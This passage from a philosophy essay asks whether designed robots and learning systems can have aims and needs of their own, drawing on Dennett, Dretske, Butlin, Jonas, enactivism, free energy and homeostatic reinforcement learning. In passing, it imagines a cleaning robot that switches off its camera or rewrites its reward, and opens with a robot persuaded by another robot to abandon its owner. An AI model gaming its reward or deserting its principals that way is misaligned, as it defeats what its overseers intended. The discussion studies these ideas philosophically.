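The robot's disloyalty is also a problem for the view that its aims are borrowed, whatever we think of the comparison with genes. Suppose another robot persuades it to abandon you in a desert and spend the next century building a dam. Neither you nor the engineers ever wanted a dam, so if the robot aims to build one, it didn't borrow that aim from any of you. Fodor and Searle would have to say that it only behaves *as if* it had that aim. That may be correct, but it isn't the same as saying that the aim belongs to the designer.

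### Can natural selection lend us an aim?

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, argues that a designed origin isn't enough to make intentionality derived. Our intentionality is derived only if something outside us at least partly explains it, but such an explanation isn't sufficient. The moon explains the tides, for example, but nobody thinks the tides derive anything from the moon in this sense.

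Nanay also notes that biologists and philosophers disagree about how much natural selection explains. Elliott Sober argues that it only eliminates individuals. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a useful trait. Her brother lacks it and dies, while she survives and passes it on to her daughter. The daughter has the trait because she inherited her mother's mutation, and her uncle's death doesn't explain why she has it. Karen Neander replies that selection does help explain traits when it acts over many generations, because new mutations build on whatever survived earlier rounds. Nanay allows that Dennett needs to explain only why minds like ours are present in the population, not why any one person has such a mind. Dennett still relies on a disputed claim about evolution.

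The more basic objection is that natural selection doesn't intend anything. A breeder has an aim and chooses the sheep that suit it, but nobody does the choosing in nature. In a reply quoted by Leiter Reports (2007), Fodor complained that Darwin had overplayed the analogy between breeding and natural selection. Before the hibernation robot existed, its owner already wanted to reach 2401, so the robot could get its aim from the owner, whereas our genes never had any aims to give us.

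Dennett himself asks how our literal intentionality could depend on something metaphorical. He answers that selection can favor a feature for one reason and not another without representing either reason, as it favored hearts for pumping and not for thumping. He also thinks that the borrowing of intentionality has to stop somewhere, and that it is better to stop at a mindless process than at a mind whose powers nobody can explain. In a later reply to critics, he treats explanations in terms of beliefs and desires as continuous with explanations in terms of adaptation. One critic, Ringen, asked him to choose between treating selection as a mechanism with no purposes in it and accepting that there are real, irreducible purposes in nature.

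I think "derived" could mean two things here. It could mean that something outside a creature explains why it has its aims, or that somebody else had those aims first and they count as the creature's only by extension. Natural selection may make our aims derived in the first sense, but it can't in the second, because it has no aims to pass on. So Dennett's argument doesn't show that our aims are derived in the second sense. It does show that having been designed is a poor reason for saying that a robot's are. Anyone who says so needs to show that the designer's intentions make the robot's case different from ours.

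### Acquiring aims by learning

Fred Dretske thought that designers' intentions do make a difference, at least to begin with. When Dennett told him about the hibernation robot, he wrote back that we could in principle build an artifact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it at the moment of creation. The functions that engineers give the robot are only *assigned* functions, however well they have foreseen its surroundings. After some days or years of learning from the world, its states could acquire functions that nobody had assigned. (Dretske wasn't consistent about this. In 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because it would have to be a product of learning and so couldn't be artificial.)

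Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains why learning matters so much with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in front of it. It pecks at some, finds them palatable, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. The link between seeing and pecking formed partly because the state occurred when red pellets were present, so what the state indicates helps explain what the bird does. A builder made the link in a thermostat, and evolution made it in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color at the height of summer. Dretske didn't count the thermostat or the plant as acting.

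Fodor objected that Dretske's account requires a sharp line between when a state is acquiring its meaning and when it has one. If the bird pecks at a red bead on its second day, it could be making an error, or it could still be learning a state that means "red pellet or red bead". Fodor also raised the problem of unlearned states, and Dretske replied that he didn't think there were any innate beliefs. Dennett's counterexample is the newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest. It surely has no idea why it does this, but the behavior has a purpose that has to do with the cuckoo.

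Dennett added that if trial and error within one life can produce original functions, trial and error over many generations should be able to as well. If engineers built fifty circuits and kept the one that found fungus best, Dennett would say that this selection gave the circuit a function, as it did for the coin tester in Panama. Dretske would say that the function was still assigned, because the engineers knew what they wanted. A program could run the fifty trials without them, but somebody would have to specify how to score the results.

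Butlin agrees with Dretske that agents need a history of learning, but thinks only some kinds of learning are enough. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it guessed what was in a picture, received the correct label and adjusted itself slightly. Over time, the internal patterns that went with pictures of pandas came to cause the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore satisfies Dretske's conditions as well as the bird does, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

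AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*, in which the system gets the right answer each time and its guess has no effect on which picture comes next. In *reinforcement learning*, the system gets only a score, or reward, and what it does now affects the situation it will face next. Butlin's main example is a network that learned to play Atari games at a human level in 2015, with changes in the game score as its reward. It kept an estimate, Q, of how much reward would eventually follow from each action in each situation. After each move, it adjusted the estimate in the direction of an error term:

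R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, Q(s, a) is its old estimate for the action it took, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action now available. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less.

A fungus-seeking robot that learns in this way might get a reward of 20 for a meal, with γ set to 0.9 and fungus on the far side of a ridge. Climbing the ridge earns no reward itself, so at first the robot gives climbing a value of 0. Once it has learned that going down the other side is worth 20, the error for climbing is 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 0, or 18. The robot then raises its estimate for climbing and begins to climb the ridge because doing so leads to a meal.

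For Butlin, a system is an agent with goals when its behavior comes from a process that includes learning and is sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning how much an action contributes to later success. AlexNet has parts with functions, as a body has a heart, but it has no goal as a whole. A robot programmed with a route through a maze makes each turn in order to reach the exit, but it isn't an agent either, because it didn't learn to do so. A system that learned from labeled examples to copy a reinforcement learner also isn't an agent, even though it behaves identically. A system that learned by reinforcement remains an agent even if it can no longer learn, because its history still explains what it does.

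Fodor's whistle is less of a problem for this account, because an aim can plausibly become a system's own by degrees, whereas it is hard to see how a belief could be gradually false. Butlin says that a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of its behavior.

A different worry is that someone else chose the reward. The robot discovered for itself that climbing the ridge leads to reward, but the engineers set the reward for a meal at 20. If they had rewarded walking in circles, it would have learned to do that. So learning is a stronger reason to call the robot's means its own than to call its ultimate end its own. Butlin isn't trying to settle who owns that end. People don't choose to like sugar or dislike pain, so if we must choose a standard for it to be ours, many of our aims aren't ours either.

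### Made for use, or explained by intentions

John Basl and Ronald Sandler, who think even corkscrews have a good of their own, asked what Taylor meant by "derivative". Moosavi describes the two meanings they considered. A thing's ends are *use-derivative* if the thing exists only to serve someone else's purpose. They are *explanatory-derivative* if we can explain them adequately only by mentioning someone else's ends and intentions.

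A thing made for someone's use can still have ends of its own. A sheep that farmers have selectively bred exists because people wanted sheep like it, so it is as much made for use as a machine is. But breaking its legs would be bad for the sheep, whatever the farmer thinks.

Suppose two parents want a musician in the family. They fill the house with instruments, praise every tune, and bring up a daughter who wants above all to play the cello. We can't explain her ambition without mentioning theirs, but it is still hers. If her parents changed their minds and begged her to study law, she might well go on practicing.

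Basl and Sandler conclude that neither kind of derivativeness matters. Their examples do show that neither is enough to disqualify a thing from having ends of its own. But a sheep is alive and can suffer, and the cellist has desires, so we have independent reasons to think that each has ends of its own. We can't infer that a robot has ends of its own just because its origins don't rule them out.

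Moosavi thinks that Taylor had a third meaning in mind, or should have, in which an artifact's ends count as ends only because of ours. If a car popped into existence by chance in a world without people, it would have all its usual powers, but it would not be for carrying passengers. This dependence is constitutive, not causal, because it concerns what makes something an end rather than how it came about. Growing long wool is an end for the sheep only because of our ends, but survival is an end for it regardless of ours.

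That is the most useful of the three meanings because it distinguishes the cellist from the car and the sheep from its fleece. But it can't settle disputed cases, such as the self-rebuilding robot whose owners have disappeared.

### Acting of its own accord

Some philosophers ask the same question about action. In 1981 Lynne Rudder Baker argued that computers can't act. To act, she said, you must be able to form intentions, and to intend something is to think, with approval, "I shall do it." That takes a first-person point of view, which no description from outside can replace. Oedipus, for example, can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realizing that he is demanding his own capture. Baker held that a program can only apply rules to the information it receives, and that no amount of information about a machine would make the machine think of itself as "I".

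In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) replies that this asks too much even of people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the saber-toothed tiger" before climbing would lose time and probably be killed. Berkich prefers Donald Davidson's account, on which you act intentionally if you favor some result, believe your action will bring it about, and act because of that attitude and belief. The attitude and belief must also cause the action in the right way. Someone who wants to reach London, England, but boards a flight to London, Ontario, by mistake, and gets there only because a hijacker diverts the plane, has succeeded by luck. On a modest reading of this account, the agent needs to represent itself but doesn't need to be self-conscious.

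Berkich also thinks Baker's picture of programming is too simple. It fits a toy car that came with a set of notched plastic disks, each of which steered it along a different route chosen in advance by whoever cut the notches. It would not fit a car that cut new notches when it detected an obstacle, or changed them when it detected that it was farther from its goal. Other programs evolve by mutation and elimination, or write further programs, so that no programmer may know how they work. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity received their destinations from mission control, but they mapped the ground and chose their own routes. Berkich calls this the crudest sort of intention, and adds that we would still need to show that a computer can have beliefs and attitudes.

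*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a teaching page from Berkich's university, Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, argues the opposite. In its example, a paranoid survivalist called Ted rigs a gun with strings so that it fires when anyone opens his door. Later he replaces it with an armed robot that recognizes faces and adds people to its list of friends when it sees Ted talking to them normally. It spares the regular postman but kills his substitute. We would scrap the robot and lock up Ted, just as we would have if the string had pulled the trigger. The page concludes that a designed and programmed machine can have only derived agency. If the machine learns, its agency comes from whoever rewards and punishes it, and if it surprises its designer, that only makes the designer more impressive.

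Parents and teachers reward and punish children too, so an argument that denies agency to every learner with a trainer would deny it to most of us. Blame is also a poor guide to whose aim was behind an act. When an attack dog bites a visitor, a court may hold the owner responsible, but that doesn't mean the dog had no aim in biting.

Some machines have aims that belong entirely to someone else. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined an android that looks and behaves like a person, but whose programmer stays connected and controls its every thought and movement. The teaching page points out that this android is really a remote-controlled vehicle. If it insults you, you should be angry with the operator. The three fungus-seeking robots are different because each would keep looking for fungus without anyone controlling it.

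### Giving the robots new jobs

We can now apply the three meanings of "derivative" to the robots. I assume that engineers designed all three for somebody's use.

| Aim | Made for someone's use? | Explained only by someone's intentions? | An aim only because it serves someone else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep: staying alive | Yes | No | No |
| Sheep: growing very long wool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daughter: playing the cello | No | Yes | No |
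| Battery robot: refueling | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Self-rebuilding robot: repairing itself | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Collector robot: gathering specimens | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two columns don't distinguish between the robots, and a robot with a "yes" in either could still have an aim of its own. Only the last column gives a reason to disqualify a robot, and it clearly disqualifies the collector. Dretske and Butlin would disqualify all three because none of them has learned anything. On their view, the robots could qualify later if experience began to shape where and how they searched.

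A robot's task can change after it leaves the factory. Suppose the museum sells the collector robot to a restaurant. The museum welcomed poisonous fungi, but the restaurant doesn't. Bringing in a death cap counts as success the day before the sale and as failure the day after, although nothing in the robot has changed. The same thing happened to the coin tester when it was moved to Panama. But the new owner has to adopt the robot for the new purpose, not just use it that way once. In Moosavi's example, a driver who once uses a car to frighten cyclists doesn't make that the car's function.

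A change of task doesn't always mean that the aims were someone else's. The panda's "thumb" is a wrist bone that evolved a new use, stripping bamboo, but it still served the panda, as it had served the panda's ancestors. Selling the collector robot, by contrast, changes who the fungus is for.

If the self-rebuilding robot stops guarding a warehouse and starts delivering mail, fungus still mends its joints, and the same meals are still good for them. But the battery robot also needs the same fuel in its new job, and so does a car with a new owner, because every owner wants a machine that runs. An aim can therefore stay the same through any number of owners and still come from each of them in turn.

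Imagining the robots without an owner is more revealing. The collector robot piles up specimens that nobody wants. The battery robot refuels, wanders about with no work to do, and refuels again. Refueling now only keeps it running, so refueling is an aim of its own only if running is somehow good for the robot. The self-rebuilding robot's meals also keep it running, but they keep it from falling apart as well.

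## Must a thing be able to die in order to need?

Without fungus, the battery robot stops and the self-rebuilding robot falls apart. Some philosophers think this difference decides whether a robot needs anything, because only a thing that must act to keep existing has needs of its own. On their view, a machine that can sit safely on a shelf has only the needs that people assign to it.

Being breakable isn't enough, since even a rock is breakable. The thesis is about things that perish if they do nothing.

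### Running and resting

Hans Jonas gave the thesis its best-known form. He complained that machines serve purposes without having any, and asked whether a target-seeking torpedo, which has a sensor, a motor and a connection between them, is enough of a "whole" to have a purpose. He thought that animals also have something between sensing and moving, which he called concern.

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, build on Jonas's explanation of where concern comes from. Jonas wrote that a feedback machine can be running or at rest, and "in either state the machine exists", but an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". A torpedo switched off and stored in a warehouse is still a torpedo. An animal constantly breaks down and replaces its own material, and if that stops for good, only a carcass remains. Froese and Ziemke call the torpedo's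 way of existing "being by being" and the animal's "being by doing".

But why should having to keep going give a thing any concern? Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, find that Jonas's answer rests on several ideas. One is that science leaves purposes out as a matter of method, so it hasn't shown that there are none. Another is that people who deny that purposes exist contradict themselves by denying it. A third is that, given evolution, humans are unlikely to be the only creatures with purposes. Metabolism then helps identify which beings have them. Someone who rejects the other ideas can therefore agree that animals must keep going and still say that this is only chemistry.

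Froese and Ziemke admit in a note that the link between a precarious existence and a meaningful point of view is not logically necessary. They ask readers to judge the claim by how well it fits into a larger theory. That is a fair defense, but it means we can't settle the question just by pointing out that a robot survives being switched off.

### Precariousness

Ezequiel Di Paolo and other *enactivists*, who think that minds arise from the way living things maintain themselves, turned Jonas's idea into conditions for a machine to meet. Froese and Ziemke's version has two conditions, autonomy and adaptivity.

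A system has *autonomy*, in this sense, if its processes form a closed network in which each process helps to keep another going and depends on another. The network must also be precarious, meaning that the processes would run down without it. Froese and Ziemke trace the idea to Kant, who described a tree as both cause and effect of itself. The parts of a watch, like those of a tree, are there for the sake of the whole, but no gear in a watch makes another gear.

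The battery robot fails this condition. Its motor carries it to the fungus and the fungus powers its motor, but this loop doesn't maintain the wheels or the casing. A wheel taken off and left on a bench would last as long as it would have on the robot. A wheel from the self-rebuilding robot would crumble on the bench because nothing would be repairing it. The self-rebuilding robot may pass, provided that its repair equipment also decays and gets repaired. A repair arm that never wore out would be more like a mechanic attached to the robot than a part of it.

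Di Paolo added *adaptivity* because a system might keep itself going by luck. A cell in a rich broth could go on renewing itself without ever responding to danger. An adaptive system detects that it is approaching the limit of what it can survive and changes direction. The self-rebuilding robot does this when its "low" signal turns it toward food. The other two robots respond to their signals in the same way, but neither is approaching the end of its existence.

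A candle flame must keep burning to exist, but it does nothing different when the wax is running out. Because it lacks this adaptivity, enactivists have a reason to deny that it has needs.

Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with two inputs that its designer labeled hunger and thirst. The inputs affected the robot's behavior, but Froese and Ziemke argue that labeling the inputs this way did not make them the robot's own motives.

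### Three senses of metabolism

Jonas thought that concern comes from metabolism, but people use the word "metabolism" loosely. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, distinguishes three senses of it. Boden asks what counts as alive, not what has needs, but the distinctions are useful for both questions.

In the weakest sense, metabolism is just dependence on energy, which even a computer program has. The code strings in the biologist Tom Ray's virtual world copy themselves and compete for computer memory, and they vanish if the computer loses power. All three robots metabolize in this sense, if we mean their activity and not their hardware.

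A stronger sense requires a creature to have its own supply of energy and to use it for what it does. Grey Walter's robot "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, built around 1950, met this requirement. They moved around the floor and stopped from time to time to recharge. The battery robot meets it too, but the collector robot doesn't, because its "reserve" is only a number. Boden likewise excludes simulated animals whose energy levels go up when they eat, because they store no real energy.

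In the strongest sense, a creature also builds and maintains its body with the matter and energy it takes in, and Boden thinks this is the sense biologists use. The battery robot fails because its body is there from the start. The self-rebuilding robot comes much closer, but Boden also requires a complex set of interlocking biochemical processes. In the journal version, Boden (1999) says explicitly that this sense excludes robots that are not biochemical. A robot that grew its joints from fungal protein might therefore pass, but one that made them from steel would not.

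Boden's reasons support the demand for complexity better than the demand for biochemistry. A body that makes its own materials and survives lean times has to convert energy, store it, release it and get rid of waste. Boden allows that the chemistry need not be based on carbon. If a steel robot did all this, it would be odd to say it needed nothing just because it was made of steel. Even if it weren't alive, we would need a further argument that only living things have needs before concluding that it had none.

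### Habits and free energy

Robots that make their own bodies have proved hard to build. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, take up Di Paolo's suggestion of giving robots habits instead. A habit can be precarious too. The nerves, muscles and surroundings that support it stay organized only if the person keeps practicing it, and that organization makes the person likely to repeat it. A robot with such habits would have something to keep up, even if its body never wore out.

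But one of their examples is smoking. Cigarettes keep the habit going and harm the smoker, much as avoiding feared places sustains panic disorder. So even if a robot's habit needs something, it doesn't follow that the robot does. We would also have to show that the robot's own good consists in keeping up its habits.

To model such robots, Kiverstein and colleagues use the *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. Living things stay within a small range of the states they could be in. Fish stay in water, for example, and people keep a steady body temperature. The *surprise* of a sensory state *s* is −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability that this kind of creature will be in *s*. A state with probability 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, while one with probability 0.001 has a surprise of about 6.9. A creature that keeps its surprise low tends to stay in states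 it can survive.

It can't work out the surprise directly, because that would mean considering every possible cause of what it senses. It can work out its free energy, which is

F = −ln p(s) + D

where D measures how far its estimate of those causes is from the best possible estimate. D is never negative, so the surprise is never greater than F. The creature can lower F by improving its estimate or by acting, as when it eats before its blood sugar drops too far. On this treatment, its needs are for whatever keeps it within its usual range.

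The mathematics of active inference fits too many things. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam can come to swing in step, and we can describe each as estimating the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this *mere* active inference. In *adaptive* active inference, a system compares possible courses of action and chooses the one with the lowest expected free energy, balancing what it prefers against what it could learn. They cite a simulated bacterium that learned when to run toward food and when to tumble and explore.

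This excludes the pendulums but not the collector robot. If we gave that robot a preference for a count above 30 and let it plan ahead, it would choose actions in the same way as the bacterium. We couldn't tell from the equations whether a low count would harm the robot. Kiverstein and colleagues accept that the free energy principle needs enactivism to explain how things come to matter to an agent. Some critics doubt that the principle can even describe agents properly. They argue that its mathematics applies only when a system and its surroundings affect each other symmetrically, whereas an agent is supposed to regulate the relationship.

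### Mortal computation

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that nothing running on an ordinary digital computer can really care about anything. Researchers try to align AI systems with human values, but Kiefer argues that to value anything at all, a system would need *mortal computation*, in which the software dies with its hardware.

A digital circuit treats any voltage within a certain range as a 1, so small fluctuations make no difference. That is why the same program can run on another machine. Kiefer argues that small fluctuations in a brain affect what happens on larger scales, so there is no separate program to copy. Kiefer compares a digital agent to a sign made of flaming letters. The fire spreads by itself, but the message depends on a shape that someone else gave it, and light bulbs could display the same message just as well.

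Kiefer also argues that a digital agent would have no motive to change the basic rules that turn rewards into actions, because all its motives depend on those rules. It might still change other parts of itself, as a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera or even rewrite the reward. People can change their habits, and sometimes even deep fears. Kiefer thinks this is because living things have a built-in tendency toward variety, or entropy, which their structure channels without fixing what they do. A program that penalizes a low reserve lacks this freedom because the penalty is another fixed rule.

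This is a real difference, but it doesn't settle where a motive comes from. Kiefer concedes that when people try to change their desires, they may always do it because of desires they already have. It's also hard to see why physical randomness should make a motive one's own. Kiefer mentions a suggestion that replacing a software random number generator with a hardware one would be a first step toward mortal computation. If the battery robot used a hardware generator to pick its route, it would need fungus just as much as before.

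Mortal computation is also different from precariousness. An analog chip could use its own electrical noise to compute without having to do anything to stay in existence. The self-rebuilding robot would still have to eat or fall apart if its controller were digital, but Kiefer would deny that it cared. Kiefer also doesn't think that caring is basically about self-preservation, and says that clinging to one's own form at all costs is what cancer does. Kiefer counts a fire as a minimal form of life, and accepts that plankton share our basic capacity to value things.

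### Necessary, sufficient or just useful

Here, a thing is "mortal" if it must act to go on existing. People who say that needs come from being mortal may be making any of three claims.

| Claim | What it implies about the robots | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Being mortal is necessary for need | The battery robot has no needs of its own | Something that has needs but isn't mortal |
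| Being mortal is sufficient for need | The self-rebuilding robot has needs of its own | Something that is mortal but has no needs |
| Being mortal is a good way to produce needs | Neither verdict follows | Needs that arise just as readily without it |

Jonas seems to treat mortality as both necessary and sufficient for concern. He denied the torpedo any concern because it can rest, which makes mortality necessary. He also said that we attribute concern to anything that exists by constantly regenerating itself, which makes mortality sufficient. The flame is a counterexample to sufficiency unless we also require adaptivity or accept, as Kiefer might, that fires are alive in a small way.

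Every creature with undisputed needs can die, but every such creature is also made of cells, and few people would conclude from that alone that needs require cells. Life on Earth shows one way in which needs arose. To decide whether there could be others, we have to look at harder cases.

### Things that stop and start again

Tardigrades are animals mostly under a millimeter long. When a tardigrade's surroundings dry up, it can curl up and lose nearly all its water, until its metabolism is too slow to detect. Years later, a drop of water can set it walking again. Biologists call this state *cryptobiosis*, or hidden life. Fertility clinics similarly suspend human embryos in liquid nitrogen, and some have grown into healthy children after decades in storage.

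A dried tardigrade is at rest and still exists, like the torpedo in the warehouse. Yet it seems to need to stay out of fire, and to need water if it's ever to move again. A frozen embryo seems to need its freezer to keep working, although it does nothing to keep itself cold. If these really are needs, a thing can have them while doing nothing to stay in existence.

Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, the biologists who introduced the idea of autopoiesis, did not allow for such pauses. Boden quotes their view that a living system that stops producing itself has died. On that view, either a dried tardigrade's chemistry never quite stops, or the animal dies and another one begins in the same body. Boden thinks that if a frozen spore turned out to have no metabolism at all, we could still say it was in suspended animation, as long as it could start again under the right conditions. But by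 that standard, a battery robot that has stood empty for a century seems to be in suspended animation too.

The best answer is that an active tardigrade eventually starves if it can't find food, and no later meal will revive it. Even to dry out safely, it usually has to dry slowly while its body makes protective changes. The battery robot, by contrast, can run out of fuel at any moment without harm. So we could restate the thesis as the claim that a thing has needs only if, at some stage of its existence, doing nothing would destroy it. The tardigrade meets this condition, and so does the embryo, which would die if its cells stopped working at room temperature.

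The restated thesis blurs the line between the robots. Suppose the battery robot has one bearing that wears away as it turns, and the robot renews it with grease from the fungus. The robot now renews a small part of itself, and it's unclear how many more such parts it would need to count as mortal. Or suppose the robot loses everything it has learned when the power fails. Its hardware would survive without its habits, which might be what matters on the view that Kiverstein and colleagues defend.

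### Needs beyond survival

In Greek myth, Tantalus stands forever in a pool that drains away whenever he bends to drink. He can't die of thirst, but he surely needs water, or at least some relief. His thirst would be just as hard to bear even if a defender of Jonas could explain it as left over from a life in which it could have killed him.

So a thing can have some needs without being able to die. But the example works because Tantalus suffers. If he felt nothing and nothing could damage him, there would be little reason to say that he needed water in his own right. The claim that a thing must be able to die in order to need is therefore much more plausible for things without feeling, which probably include all three robots.

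People also want many things that do nothing for their survival. A cellist needs to practice to stay good at the cello, but she could live just as long without playing. Jonas held that an animal that can feel strives to keep feeling, not just to keep metabolizing, so each new ability brings something new to preserve. This fits the cellist well, because her skill would fade if she stopped playing.

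The idea that a creature's mortal life is the source of all its concerns is less help in explaining why a person wants to see the northern lights once, or gives up their life for a stranger. Seeing the lights preserves nothing, and the sacrifice ends the person's life. Defenders can reply that only a mortal creature could come to have such wants. That may be true of how wants arise, but it doesn't show that what people want must help to keep anything going.

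### Simulated food

Suppose we put the self-rebuilding robot in a computer simulation. Its simulated joints decay, and it falls apart without simulated fungus. Does it need simulated fungus?

Boden would say no. The 1990s computer game *Creatures* has furry animals called norns, which get hungry, learn and can be poisoned. Their bodies run on 255 made-up chemicals, and some players mourned when a norn died. But Boden holds that norns are not alive, because "there is no actual glucose, and no actual metabolism", and that they neither enjoy nor suffer what happens to them.

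*Functionalists* hold that whether a thing has needs depends on its pattern of causes and effects, whatever it's made of. Christopher Langton, who organized the first conference on artificial life, called life a property of how matter is organized and not of the matter itself. A simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and functionalists think needing is like adding. On this view, the simulated robot needs simulated fungus just as the real robot needs fungus, provided its parts depend on each other and on the fungus in the same way.

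They can also explain why the simulated robot differs from the collector robot, even though each robot's reserve is only a number. When the simulated robot's number reaches zero, its other parts break down, and the pattern that was looking for fungus disappears.

The dependence is clearest when nobody has programmed in a rule such as "if hungry, die". Boden describes a simulated cell that Milan Zeleny made in the 1970s from about twenty simple rules. A catalyst turns units of raw material into links, which join up into a membrane around it. The membrane lets raw material in but keeps the catalyst from escaping, so the catalyst can keep making new links to close the gap when one breaks. If someone kept removing the raw material, the membrane would eventually break up for good. Maturana and Varela agreed that the cell was autopoietic, but they argued that it was not alive, because it did not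 produce itself in physical space.

Enactivists can reply that the parts of a living body that do the work also decay, which is a better objection than that the glucose isn't real. In a simulation, the computer applies the rules, and neither depends on the cell. When a simulated link "breaks", the memory that stores it is undamaged. A programmer could stop all decay by deleting one rule, or restore the cell from a saved copy.

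Functionalists can answer that the laws of physics don't depend on animals either. Engineers also chose the materials that make the real robot decay, and a technician with enough spare parts could rebuild it from a plan. Enactivists can still reply that the simulated cell's parts decay only at one level of description, while the hardware underneath stays intact. That difference is real, but it counts against simulated needs only if needing something requires decay at every level.

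Kiefer says that even if our own universe is a simulation, the distinction between living things and simulations would still hold inside it, though it would be rather ironic. This seems to concede that simulated beings can have needs, since we would still need to eat even if the computer running the simulation lost nothing when we starved.

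## Building needs into learning systems and robots

Engineers have been building machines with something like needs since the 1940s. Their designs differ mostly in how much a shortage affects the machine. In the simplest ones, it changes only a reading. In others it changes how the machine learns, and in a few it cuts off the machine's power.

### A quantity to keep within limits

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished a machine he called the *homeostat*. It had four linked units, each with a pivoting needle on top, and the position of each needle affected the currents that moved the others. When a needle swung too far from the center, a switch in its unit jumped to another of its 25 settings, which changed how the unit responded to the rest. Ashby had chosen the settings at random, so the change might help or make things worse. If the needle stayed out of range, the switch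 jumped again, and this continued through the 390,625 possible combinations of the four switches until all four needles stayed near the center.

Ashby thought of the needles as standing for an animal's *essential variables*, such as its temperature, which must stay within limits for the animal to survive. But when a needle reaches the end of its range, it only triggers the switch and does the homeostat no harm.

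Grey Walter's tortoises, built around the same time, had something real to regulate, their battery charge. A tortoise with a charged battery steered toward dim lights and away from very bright ones. Its hutch contained a charger and a bright lamp. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive to light, so the lamp stopped repelling the tortoise and began to attract it. Once the tortoise had recharged, the lamp drove it out again. The weakening battery changed the steering directly, so there was no separate gauge that could stick at 80.

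Many later designs are closer to the homeostat than to the tortoises. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, complain that earlier systems only had to keep "certain arbitrary values" within a range, which their designers then labeled homeostatic. Nothing that happened to these values affected how the systems worked. Kelkar (2021), in *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, applies the term broadly, counting habits, career goals and even the intention to raise a hand as homeostatic variables because each can go well or badly. By that standard, the collector robot's specimen count would also be a homeostatic variable.

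*Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) describes a simulated agent that looks for "food" and "friend", and notes that these terms are only illustrative because the agent has no body. It would be a mistake to conclude that such a program gets hungry.

A programmer can check whether a "hunger" variable is mislabeled by renaming it "variable 7" throughout the program, disconnecting it from the reward and the steering, and holding it at its worst value. If the machine becomes weaker, slower or less able to learn, the variable stands for something the machine depends on. If nothing else changes, only the name made it look like hunger. The battery robot's reserve passes this test, while the collector robot's count fails. A programmer could make a simulated robot pass by adding a rule that weakens its motors when the number falls.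 The number would then at least affect what the robot can do, though people would still disagree about whether simulated weakness is enough for a need.

### Reward for making up a shortage

A fixed threshold determines when the battery robot looks for food, but the robot never gets better at finding it. Reinforcement learning could fix that if somebody decides what to reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) calculate the reward from the state of the body, so the same meal is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

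Each quantity that the body regulates, such as fuel or temperature, has a set point h\*, which is its ideal level. The *drive* D measures how far the current levels h are from their set points:

D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

We take each distance from a set point, raise it to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root. The reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

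r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a robot regulates only its fuel reserve, the set point is 100, n is 4 and m is 2. At a reserve of 40, the distance from the set point is 60, so the drive is the square root of 60⁴, or 3,600. A 20-unit meal cuts the distance to 40 and the drive to 1,600, so the reward is 2,000. At a reserve of 80, the same meal cuts the drive from 400 to 0, so the reward is only 400.

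Using up fuel counts as a punishment. One step at a reserve of 40 raises the drive from 3,600 to 3,721, a punishment of 121, while one step at a reserve of 80 raises it by only 41.

Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 because the formula then matches several facts about animals, including that a pressing need makes other rewards less attractive. If the robot is also 80 units short of water, the meal at a reserve of 40 earns about 746 instead of 2,000. The formula also favors safe options. At a reserve of 60, a certain meal of 20 units earns 1,200, while an even chance of 40 units or nothing earns an average of 800.

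The scheme works only if later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Suppose two robots both start with 40 units and end with 60. The first eats at once and earns 2,000. The second loses 2,800 by letting its reserve fall to 20, then earns 4,800 by taking in 40 units. Its total is also 2,000, although it came much closer to running out. If the later reward counts for only 0.9 of its value, the second robot's total falls to 1,520, and eating at once becomes the better policy. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with any such discounting, the behavior that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time, with later deviations discounted in the same way.

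A learner with this reward can also act before a shortage begins. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin reproduce in simulation, researchers gave animals alcohol every day just after a distinctive signal. The alcohol lowered the animals' body temperature on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days because they learned to warm themselves when the signal came. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Similarly, a robot might learn to fill up before crossing bare ground, which the battery robot would never do with 31 units in reserve.

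The method is now common. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to feeding over long periods. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) rewards an agent for restoring its "health". The agent does this partly by learning how its partners respond to what it says.

A deficit reward lets a robot learn in the way Butlin requires of an agent with goals, but the designer still chooses the set points and the exponents. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution chose them in animals.

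### Paying for a full gauge

Keramati and Gutkin point out that an animal can't wait for digestion before learning that a food is good. They propose that the animal estimates from taste and smell how much a mouthful will help, and that its reward depends on this estimate, although the effect on its reserve depends on what the food actually contains.

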